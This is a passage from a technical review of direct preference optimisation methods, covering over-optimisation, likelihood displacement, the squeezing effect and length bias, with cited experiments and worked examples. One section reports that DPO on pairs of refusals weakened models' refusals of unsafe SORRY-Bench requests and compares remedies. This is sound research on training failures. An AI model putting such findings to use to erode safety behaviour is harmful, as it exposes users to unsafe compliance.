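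Every 50 steps, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers in a validation set, and the difference between them. They also had each model answer 433 prompts, including coding, reasoning and closed questions. A proprietary reward model scored the answers against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models to give the win probability.

The settings with the widest likelihood gaps did not produce the best answers. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probability, especially after about 1,000 steps, which is roughly half of one pass through UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32. The 35B model gave similar results on a second dataset of more than 100,000 pairs covering several languages, code and safety.

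Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers together. The best models tended to lie in the middle of the range. If the training objective were a reliable guide to quality, they would have combined the highest values for preferred answers with the lowest for rejected ones. Across checkpoints (saved versions of the models), a curve with one bend fit the relation between the preferred answer's log-probability and win probability better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model.

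The gap grows as training proceeds, so data from a single run can't separate the effect of a wider gap from that of longer training. Comparing settings at the same step removes that problem, and the setting with the widest gap still didn't produce the best answers. But the settings also differ in how far the model has moved from its starting point and in how much probability it assigns to the preferred answers. The experiment therefore shows that a wider gap isn't always better, but not that the width causes the decline.

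#### Diversity and factual recall

Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to more diverse text. Within each loss, the settings that lowered the preferred answers' probability most tended to produce the most varied text. They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences across answers to different prompts. Early in training, win probability rose with variety, but later it fell while variety continued to grow.

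The results were different for factual recall, which was tested with about 11,600 short questions from two trivia datasets, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Models that gave preferred answers a higher log-probability wrote answers that shared more words with the correct ones, and GPT-4o's judgments showed the same trend. A setting that slightly lowers the preferred answers' probability may therefore improve open-ended writing while weakening recall of facts, which a win rate on chat prompts would not detect.

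#### Two warning signs

According to Shi and colleagues, researchers can detect the decline without a judge by tracking how the model spreads probability over its ten most likely next tokens. The first sign is a reversal in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability.

A case with only two candidate tokens shows why entropy might rise and then fall. Suppose the model initially gives the token from the preferred answer a probability of 80% and an alternative 20%, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. As training lowers the preferred token's probability, the entropy rises to a peak of 1 bit at 50–50. If training continues to 20–80, the entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the alternative is now more likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, the turning points in entropy often coincided with those in win probability.

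The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. As that total falls, the model becomes more likely to pick an odd token from outside the ten, and may even switch languages mid-answer. This happened with the hinge loss while entropy continued to rise, so a developer who watched only for a reversal in entropy would miss it.

Shi and colleagues propose stopping training early when these signs appear, but they didn't establish a threshold that works across models. Outside researchers can't repeat the full experiment because the reward model, the 433 prompts and the 7B model are private.

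### Distance from the reference model

Many studies plot quality against KL divergence, a standard measure of drift from the reference model. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The likelihood gap is instead measured on two fixed answers, which the trained model may never write.

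How much the gap widens can differ greatly from how much the model changes overall, as measured by its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.1% each, and two other answers 49.9% each. If training makes the rejected answer almost impossible and shares its probability among the rest, the gap can grow by 25 nats while the KL divergence is only 0.001. If training instead moves all the probability from one of the 49.9% answers to the other, the gap doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.69.

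In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three losses, win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference model and then fell as they moved further. With a low β, which allows more movement, most 6.9B runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch and got worse afterwards. The 1B model moved furthest and began to get worse almost immediately. A length penalty changed the win-rate curve, but it still rose and then fell.

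To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. If x is the square root of the KL divergence, then

quality = x(a − b ln x)

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. The curve peaks where ln x = a/b − 1. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in x did about as well. The data thus support a hump without determining its exact shape.

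They also examined the reward margin more directly. They measured how often each model's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer first, and compared this accuracy with the model's win rate. The two had little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better. Like the SimPO results, this means a developer can't find the best checkpoint by choosing the one that most often ranks the preferred answer first.

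Moving further from the reference model isn't always harmful, even among well-tuned models. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues got higher win rates with a smaller β, although the model moved further. On Llama-3-Instruct, a stronger starting point, a β as large as 10 worked better. They suggested that keeping a model close to a weak reference model may do little good.

The amount of preference data probably matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a model can usefully move when its developers learn a separate reward model from M comparisons. They derived that the best possible improvement grows roughly as

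√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The useful distance therefore grows very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats.

In tests where a 70B reward model stood in for true preferences and smaller reward models learnt from up to 300,000 of its comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same limit may not apply exactly. But its finite set of preference pairs also carries limited information, which is a plausible reason for quality to stop improving while the objective continues to widen the gap.

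### Pairs on which DPO may ease off too soon

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO doesn't push hard enough on many pairs, whereas over-optimisation suggests that it pushes too hard. In these pairs, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so its push weakens as soon as the trained model improves on the reference model, even if the trained model still favours the rejected answer. The paper calls this premature satisfaction.

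In one example, β is 1 and the rejected answer's log-probability is higher than the preferred answer's by 3 nats under the reference model and by 1 nat under the trained model. The trained model still ranks the pair in the wrong order, but the reward margin is already 2, so DPO weights the pair's gradient at only 12% of its maximum. The same loss without the reference model would weight it at 73%.

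This example uses a β ten times larger than the common value of 0.1. At β = 0.1, DPO's push on the same pair would be 45% of the maximum, against 52% without the reference model, so the problem would be minor. It becomes serious again if the rejected answer starts with a large lead. If that lead is 30 nats and training reduces it to 5, DPO's push is 8% of the maximum, against 62% without the reference model. Leads of that size are plausible for long answers, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over hundreds of tokens.

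Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, changes DPO only on these pairs. Where the reference model favours the preferred answer, HyPO is identical to DPO. Where it favours the rejected answer, HyPO treats the reference model's gap as zero:

margin = β × (likelihood gap − max(0, reference model's likelihood gap))

The method thus requires a wider gap than DPO does on pairs that start in the wrong order, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Mistral and Llama 3 models and reported an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks. Meng and colleagues measured a win rate of 15.1% for DPO on Mistral-Base, which an improvement of that size would raise to 21.3%.

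Using a better reference model only partly solved the problem. Even a model already trained with SimPO, used as the reference, favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

Some of those pairs may reflect a difference in length rather than a mistaken preference. Yuan and colleagues compare total log-probabilities, while SimPO trains the average per token, so a longer preferred answer can have the higher average but the lower total. On such a pair, HyPO trains the model to make up for the difference in length. This may be risky, because when Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO, its win rate on Mistral-Base fell to 11.9%, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

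HyPO's results are consistent with the evidence of over-optimisation. The average gap can be too wide because the model keeps separating pairs it already ranks correctly, while other pairs remain in the wrong order. Focusing training more on those other pairs could improve answers even if widening every gap equally would make answers worse. However, the improvement over DPO doesn't establish this explanation, because HyPO changes both how strongly training widens the gaps and which pairs it focuses on.

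An experiment with ξ-DPO shows that narrowing wide gaps too strongly can also make answers worse. Fan and colleagues removed the correction factor that weakens the loss's pull on pairs whose gap exceeds the target, so the loss narrowed those gaps at full strength. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. Rewards fell for preferred answers and rose for rejected ones.

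When Fan and colleagues instead had the loss stop pushing on the gap once it reached the target, the win rate was 57.2%. Stopping at the target therefore barely lowered the win rate, while narrowing wider gaps undid the benefits of training. IPO also narrows gaps beyond its target, yet it reached 40.6% on the same model, so the damage depends on where the target lies and how the loss measures the gap.

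### Choosing pairs with a larger rating gap

Developers can also try to make preferences clearer before training by keeping only pairs of answers whose ratings differ by at least a set amount. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) varied this minimum in direct Nash optimisation, a method that repeats DPO over several rounds with new answers from the model being trained.

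In each round, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6 along with an answer of its own. The researchers paired answers whose ratings differed by at least the chosen minimum, then trained the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss at β = 0.1. After three rounds, GPT-4o judged the resulting model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts against its own.

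| Minimum rating gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% | 41.23% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% | 42.92% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% | 43.54% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% | 40.98% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% | 41.93% |

Every version improved on the untrained model's length-controlled win rate of 31.71%, but the minimum rating gap made little difference. The versions' win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, with no clear trend. The standard error of a single plain win rate in this study is up to 1.9 points, and Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, so the slight peak at a gap of 3 is weak evidence that 3 is the best choice.

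The largest set has 82 times as many pairs as the smallest, so at a batch size of 32, one pass takes about 4,650 updates rather than 57. The similar win rates may mean that a few clear comparisons can replace many unclear ones. They may also mean that most of the improvement comes from the first few dozen updates, whichever pairs are used. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include sets of equal size with different rating gaps.

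The study by Tsai and colleagues also doesn't settle the effect of a wider reward margin. They start each round with the current model as the reference model, so every pair's reward margin is zero at the first update. A pair rated 6 and 1 therefore gets the same initial weight as a pair rated 6 and 5. The rating gap may still affect how quickly the model learns to separate the answers, since a very poor answer has more obvious faults, but they didn't measure the margins after training.

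Using GPT-4o as the judge adds further uncertainty, because it also supplied some of the training answers, rated all of them and wrote the answers that the models had to beat. Part of the improvement could come from the models' answers resembling GPT-4o's own. This affects the comparison between rating gaps less than the comparison with the untrained model. The effect is not equal in every row, because GPT-4o's answer was the preferred one in 30% to 38% of pairs, depending on the row.

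In the same study, the learning rate had a larger effect. Win rates against an older version of GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 points between two learning rates. A poorly chosen learning rate could therefore easily hide a real effect, or create a false one, in a comparison of rating gaps or objectives.

### How general is the rise and fall?

When researchers train more strongly or for longer with a direct preference objective, answer quality commonly rises and then falls. This pattern appears in chat and summarisation, and with both GPT-4 and a reward model as judges. It is not universal, and some studies may miss the rise or the fall because they test too narrow a range.

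Fan and colleagues tested ξ-DPO with different target gaps and found only increases in win rate. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 56.4% to 57.5% when the target moved from the 90th to the 95th percentile of the initial gaps. On Mistral-Instruct, it rose from 32.4% to 33.2% when the target moved from the 97th to the 99.9th percentile. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, and a higher target might have lowered the win rate.

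IPO is the clearest exception to the fall. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation and stayed closer to the reference model than the DPO and SLiC versions did at the same β. IPO's finite target is a plausible reason. But the smallest model in those experiments deteriorated under IPO too, as did the Cohere models in Shi and colleagues' study. Tang and colleagues had earlier found a decline with the same squared loss. How well IPO protects against over-optimisation seems to depend on the size of the model and the task.

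An objective that avoids the fall also doesn't necessarily reach a higher peak. Meng and colleagues tuned each objective separately and found that IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 to 6.5 points lower than DPO's in all four of their set-ups. On Arena-Hard, IPO beat DPO in one of the four.

Even this ranking may not be reliable. For Mistral-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 26.8% for DPO and 20.3% for IPO. Fan and colleagues, using the same set-up, report 20.3% for DPO and 22.3% for IPO. The two DPO figures differ by 6.5 points, which is more than the whole effect of γ on either Mistral model. A difference of a few points between two objectives is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a wider gap.

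## Why can the preferred answer become less likely while the gap widens?

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it falls whenever the rejected answer's log-probability drops more than the preferred one's. This makes likelihood displacement possible. It is common, even though every training step also pushes the preferred answer up, because the same weights produce both answers. When training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, it also lowers that of other answers the model represents similarly, often including the preferred one.

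Earlier researchers attributed displacement to complications of real training, such as limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, and the round of imitation training before DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that it can occur without any of these.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with a single token as the answer. After a round of imitation training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. They did this for ten prompts per pair of tokens and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability.

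| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Another spelling of "no"; "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
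| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure"; "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the two words were opposites, the lost probability went to other forms of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign. When the two words were close in meaning, much of the lost probability went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred word, a shift they call catastrophic. The results were similar with IPO and with models that had not gone through the imitation training.

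Training a model to prefer "no" to "never" can make "yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on this pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "no" minus the list for "never", which raises the score of every token whose list points that way.

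Suppose each list has a single entry that measures agreement, with "never" at −3, "no" at −2 and "yes" at 2. Subtracting the entry for "never" from the entry for "no" gives +1. If the hidden state rises by 1, the score of "never" falls by 3, that of "no" falls by 2 and that of "yes" rises by 2. If the model started with 85% on "no", 10% on "yes" and 5% on "never", it now has 13% on "no", 86% on "yes" and 0.3% on "never". The loss has fallen because "no" is now 46 times as likely as "never", up from 17 times, but "yes" has become the most likely answer.

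Real lists have thousands of entries, and training changes the tokens' lists as well as the hidden state. For this more general case with one prompt and one-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

⟨w₊, w₋⟩ + Σ p(z) ⟨w_z, w₊ − w₋⟩

Here w₊, w₋ and w_z are the lists for the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token z. The probability of z is p(z), and the angle brackets stand for the product described above. The first term is large when the model represents the two tokens similarly. The second term is large when likely tokens outside the pair lie in the direction of the update.

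### How longer answers affect each other

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback of two very similar answers. The preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". The first word and its context are the same in both answers, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. Later, "coke" appears in both answers but in slightly different contexts, so the pushes no longer cancel.

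DPO often pushes the rejected answer down harder than it pushes the preferred answer up. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, broke down each DPO step into its effects on individual tokens. Apart from a factor common to both answers, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. Suppose "coke" has a probability of 90% in the preferred answer and 50% in the rejected one. The upward push is then 0.1 and the downward push 0.5. If 40% of each push carries over to the other answer, the score of "coke" changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 in the preferred answer and by −0.5 + 0.04 = −0.46 in the rejected one, so both scores fall and the gap between them widens.

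This carry-over is common. Yang and colleagues compared the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model that hadn't yet had preference training. In 71.4% of pairs, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction, so a small step taken only to lower the rejected answer's probability would also lower the preferred answer's.

Razin and colleagues developed a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let a be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer's tokens and b the same sum for the rejected answer. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

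CHES = ⟨a, b⟩ − ⟨a, a⟩

Suppose ⟨a, a⟩ is 100. The score is −100 if b is at right angles to a, 0 if b equals a, and 100 if b equals 2a. A longer rejected answer therefore tends to raise the score, because it adds more hidden states to b and these usually point in similar directions. In the pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, displacement increased with the score across all five groups. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement, so similarity inside the model matters more than shared wording.

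### The squeezing effect

When both answers become less likely, the probability they lose has to go to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland found that much of it goes to whichever output was already most likely under the model, and named this the squeezing effect.

The preferred answer can become less likely while the gap widens because of how a model converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one such step of size 1, applied to a rejected token that was already unlikely.

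| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 80% | 89.3% |
| Preferred token | 10% | 5.5% |
| Another token | 9% | 4.9% |
| Rejected token | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of the leading token's gain came from the other two tokens. If the rejected token instead starts at 50% and the leading alternative at 31%, the same step takes 18 percentage points from the rejected token, and the preferred token rises from 10% to 11.8%.

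This difference may help explain why DPO often works better on answers the model has just written than on answers from other models. Rejected answers from other sources are more likely to be ones the model would rarely write, and pushing those down lowers the probability of other answers more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also finds this effect with "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well. The loss on these pairs is small, but the downward push can remain disproportionately large.

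The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position and the model can adjust each score separately, adding that push raises the preferred token's probability from 10% to 23%. Squeezing alone therefore doesn't explain displacement. But once the two answers diverge, DPO pushes down the rejected answer's later tokens with no matching upward push in the same context, and this effect can spread to the preferred answer when the two answers have similar hidden states.

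Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for simple classifiers. Their proof guarantees that a single training step makes the rejected option less likely and the most likely alternative more likely. They describe other features as trends, including the larger drops in probability when the rejected option is already unlikely. In their DPO experiments on language models, none of the answers they tracked became more likely, including close variants of the preferred and rejected answers. They suggest that the concentration of probability may make models repeat phrases. It may also make them overconfident.

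*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the preferred answer's drop in likelihood to directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where errors grow quickly when training pushes an answer's probability down. It proposes a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

### Is the fall inevitable?

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO must make preferred answers less likely. The argument relies on the identity that, for answers drawn from the reference model, the average change in log-probability equals minus the KL divergence between the reference and trained models. KL divergence is never negative, so the average falls whenever the model changes.

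However, the identity applies to the average across the reference model's answers, so a preferred answer can still become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and training changes this to 75% and 25%. One log-probability rises by 0.41 and the other falls by 0.69, so the average falls by 0.14 even though the first answer has become more likely. Razin and colleagues also found that preferred answers became more likely on pairs with low scores.

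Once a preferred answer starts to lose probability, it may keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs and tracked the probability of each preferred answer. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. Under SquaredPO, the objective the paper proposes, the figure was 4.21%.

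The near-universal decline didn't recur with a smaller model and different data. When Pipano and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the preferred answer became less likely in 35.57% of cases with DPO and 1.64% with SquaredPO. The β of 0.01 used for Llama may also have contributed to the long decline there. At that setting, a reward margin of 1 requires the log-probability gap between the two answers to widen by 100 nats relative to the reference model, so DPO's push to widen the gap fades very slowly.

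Pipano and colleagues also found a reason in DPO's mathematics. The usual derivation penalises drift from the reference model across all possible answers, but they showed that penalising drift only on the answers in the dataset gives the same loss. If training multiplies an answer's probability by t, that answer adds an amount proportional to t ln t to the restricted penalty. The value of t ln t is 0 when the probability doesn't change and reaches its minimum, −0.37, when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. The restricted penalty is therefore lowest when both answers in the pair have lost almost two-thirds of their probability. If an answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to the restricted problem lowers both answers' probabilities by at least that much.

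This result concerns optimal solutions and doesn't predict what a particular training run will do. It shows that DPO's loss doesn't protect against displacement, although its derivation seems to imply that it does.

### Training that weakened refusals

Displacement was clearly harmful when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

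DPO made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The data contained nothing intended to keep the models helpful, so the training had no competing goal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training had to push down one refusal in favour of another. As in the one-word experiment, probability moved from similar answers to an opposite one, here compliance. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with no refusal. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model's choices weren't the main cause.

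Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Training on a separate set of answers from various models, labelled by people, also avoided the problem.

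The added term tests displacement more directly than filtering does, because it leaves the pairs unchanged. After filtering, more of the remaining pairs contrast a refusal with compliance, which makes the preferred behavior clearer than a choice between two refusals does. The larger gain from filtering may therefore come partly from better examples.

### Do repairs make answers better?

If displacement harms answers in general, objectives that reduce it should improve them. Several objectives reduce displacement by changing the quantity inside σ in DPO's loss. The table compares this quantity across objectives using the worked example from the first section. With β = 0.1, the preferred answer lost 5 nats and the rejected answer lost 30, so their implicit rewards were −0.5 and −3.0. The lower the value in the table, the more training still has to correct.

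| Objective | Quantity inside σ | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferred reward minus rejected reward | 2.5 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | Preferred reward minus f times the rejected reward | 1.0 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | DPO's margin minus λβ times the preferred answer's loss in nats | 0 |
| BPO, α = 1 | Preferred reward or −α times the rejected reward, whichever is smaller | −0.5 |

Under DPO, training on this pair is almost finished. BPO rates the pair as worse than an untrained one, which has a value of 0, and applies the whole update to the preferred answer until its likelihood recovers.

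#### Chat and summarisation

Yang and colleagues designed DPO-Shift to weaken the downward push by a factor f between 0 and 1. They proved that when the two answers' gradients are aligned, a small training step with a lower f leaves the preferred answer more likely than a DPO step would, but usually with a smaller reward margin. In their experiments, a lower f made preferred answers more likely, but the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly.

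They tested the effect on quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Setting f to 0.5 protected the preferred answers most but lost much of DPO's improvement. Milder shifts sometimes beat DPO. Of the 16 settings, including those that changed f during training, seven scored higher than DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. Comparing the best of the 16 settings with a single DPO run biases the result toward DPO-Shift, especially on a benchmark of only 80 conversations.

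DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 gives the clearest evidence that reducing displacement needn't improve answers. Yang and colleagues report that its perplexity on preferred test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the typical probability of a token in those answers was about 22% instead of 5%. But its MT-Bench score was no higher than DPO's on either model.

In a separate comparison of answers to 2,000 questions, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when f was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider how close each answer came to it. That gives an advantage to a method that keeps preferred answers probable, so the result is weaker evidence of usefulness.

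SquaredPO reduces displacement by replacing t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest when an answer's probability doesn't change. The implicit reward becomes β ln(t)/t, so a fall in the preferred answer's probability lowers the reward much more than under DPO. In the experiments, preferred answers still became less likely, but less so than with DPO. After one epoch on the Reddit data, the two methods performed about equally. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.6% and SquaredPO's was 29.2%, and their MT-Bench scores differed by 0.001.

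The methods diverged with longer training. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those of the untrained model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline in the preferred answers' likelihood seen with DPO, but barely improved on the untrained model. It also limits the gap. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a gap of 100 nats to reach a margin of 1, while SquaredPO needs only about 3.4 nats if the preferred answer's likelihood stays the same, because lowering the rejected answer's likelihood also produces a larger reward. The result therefore can't show whether SquaredPO avoided the decline by protecting the preferred answers or by keeping the gap narrow.

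#### Mathematics

The largest reported gains come from mathematics. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models write eight solutions to each problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems was 18.8% with DPO and 28.9% with BPO.

More than half of that 10.1-point gain comes from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems. Accuracy there rose from 12.5% to 40%, a difference of 11 correct answers. BPO was also ahead on the other four tests, by 5 to 7 points each.

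On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO reached 46.7% accuracy and DPO 41.0%, a gain of 5.7 points. The paper's abstract gives the gain over DPO as 11.7 points because it starts from 35.0%, the accuracy of the untrained model. DPO-Positive, introduced by Pal and colleagues in 2024, reached 44.9%. A version of the model trained only to imitate solutions reached 44.4%, so much of BPO's and DPO-Positive's advantage over DPO may come from avoiding damage that imitation training also avoids.

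The benefit of BPO's margin depended on the loss. Compared with the usual margin, it improved accuracy by 3.5 points with DPO's logistic loss and 5.0 points with SLiC's hinge loss, but only 0.8 points with IPO's squared loss. Protecting the preferred answer less strictly also helped, and results were best with an α of 0.3 to 0.5.

DPO may have been at a disadvantage in these tests. Sun et al. report only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is about ten times the rate that Yang et al. and Pipano et al. used. A rate that suits BPO may be too high for DPO, which has no comparable restraint on the preferred answer's likelihood.

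#### How strong were the DPO baselines?

None of these three studies reports a separate search for DPO's best settings. Pipano and colleagues used standard settings for DPO and didn't tune SquaredPO, which if anything favours DPO in the first epoch. But training for four epochs at those settings tests overtraining rather than DPO at its best. Yang and colleagues largely followed Meng and colleagues' settings but tried many values of f.

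Meng and colleagues ran a better-tuned comparison, in which they tuned each objective separately. One of these, CPO, adds a likelihood term for the preferred answer. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but better on Arena-Hard. CPO also doesn't use a reference model, so neither difference isolates the effect of the added term. Still, the mixed result gives little reason to expect a general gain from keeping preferred answers likely.

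### When is displacement harmful?

The harm depends on which answers gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. An open question has many good answers, and a model can become less likely to write the preferred one because it now writes something equally good or better. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many chat models despite it. Shi and colleagues support this view with their finding that answers can improve while the preferred answer becomes modestly less likely.

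The downward push may be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's upward and downward pushes and found that, later in training, the downward push affected behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests this may help DPO generalise better than imitation training. Removing the downward push to protect the preferred answer could therefore remove part of that advantage.

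Displacement is more dangerous when only a narrow group of answers is acceptable and both answers in the pair belong to it. The clearest case is a pair of refusals to an unsafe request, because lowering the probability of one can shift probability away from refusals in general. The risk is lower when one answer refuses and the other complies.

The effect is less clear in mathematics, because a correct solution can lose probability either to another correct solution, which doesn't reduce accuracy, or to a wrong one, which can. Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit both possibilities. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DPO lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 6.7%, while BPO raised it to 30.0%. On MinervaMath, DPO raised accuracy from 13.2% to 39.3%, compared with 31.2% for BPO. Developers can't tell a harmless change from a harmful one by the preferred answer's log-probability alone, so they also need to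 sample new answers during training and check their quality.

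## Do wider gaps make answers longer?

DPO usually makes a model's answers longer, but the width of the gap poorly predicts by how much. Raters and judge models often favour long answers, so the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer than the rejected ones. DPO gives long answers extra weight because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. The judges that grade the trained model may also favour length, so developers who tune for win rate can end up choosing the settings that produce the most text.

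### Why long answers produce large margins

Suppose training makes every token of the preferred answer about 2% more likely than under the reference model, a gain of 0.02 nats per token, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. A preferred answer of 100 tokens gains 2 nats, and one of 500 tokens gains 10. At β = 0.1, the reward margins are 0.2 and 1.0. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 for the short answer and to 0.31 for the long one, although the change per token is the same. When the reward sums the change over all tokens, part of the reward gap between answers of different lengths reflects length rather than quality. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives this as the reason for training with the average change per token.

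The same multiplication applies to rejected answers. If every token of a 500-token rejected answer becomes 2% less likely, the margin also reaches 1.0. Summing therefore gives long answers more influence whether they are preferred or rejected, and Meng and colleagues note that the larger gradient updates from long answers can dominate DPO training. If long answers were preferred and rejected equally often, these updates would largely oppose each other. In data where the preferred answers are longer, summing amplifies the imbalance.

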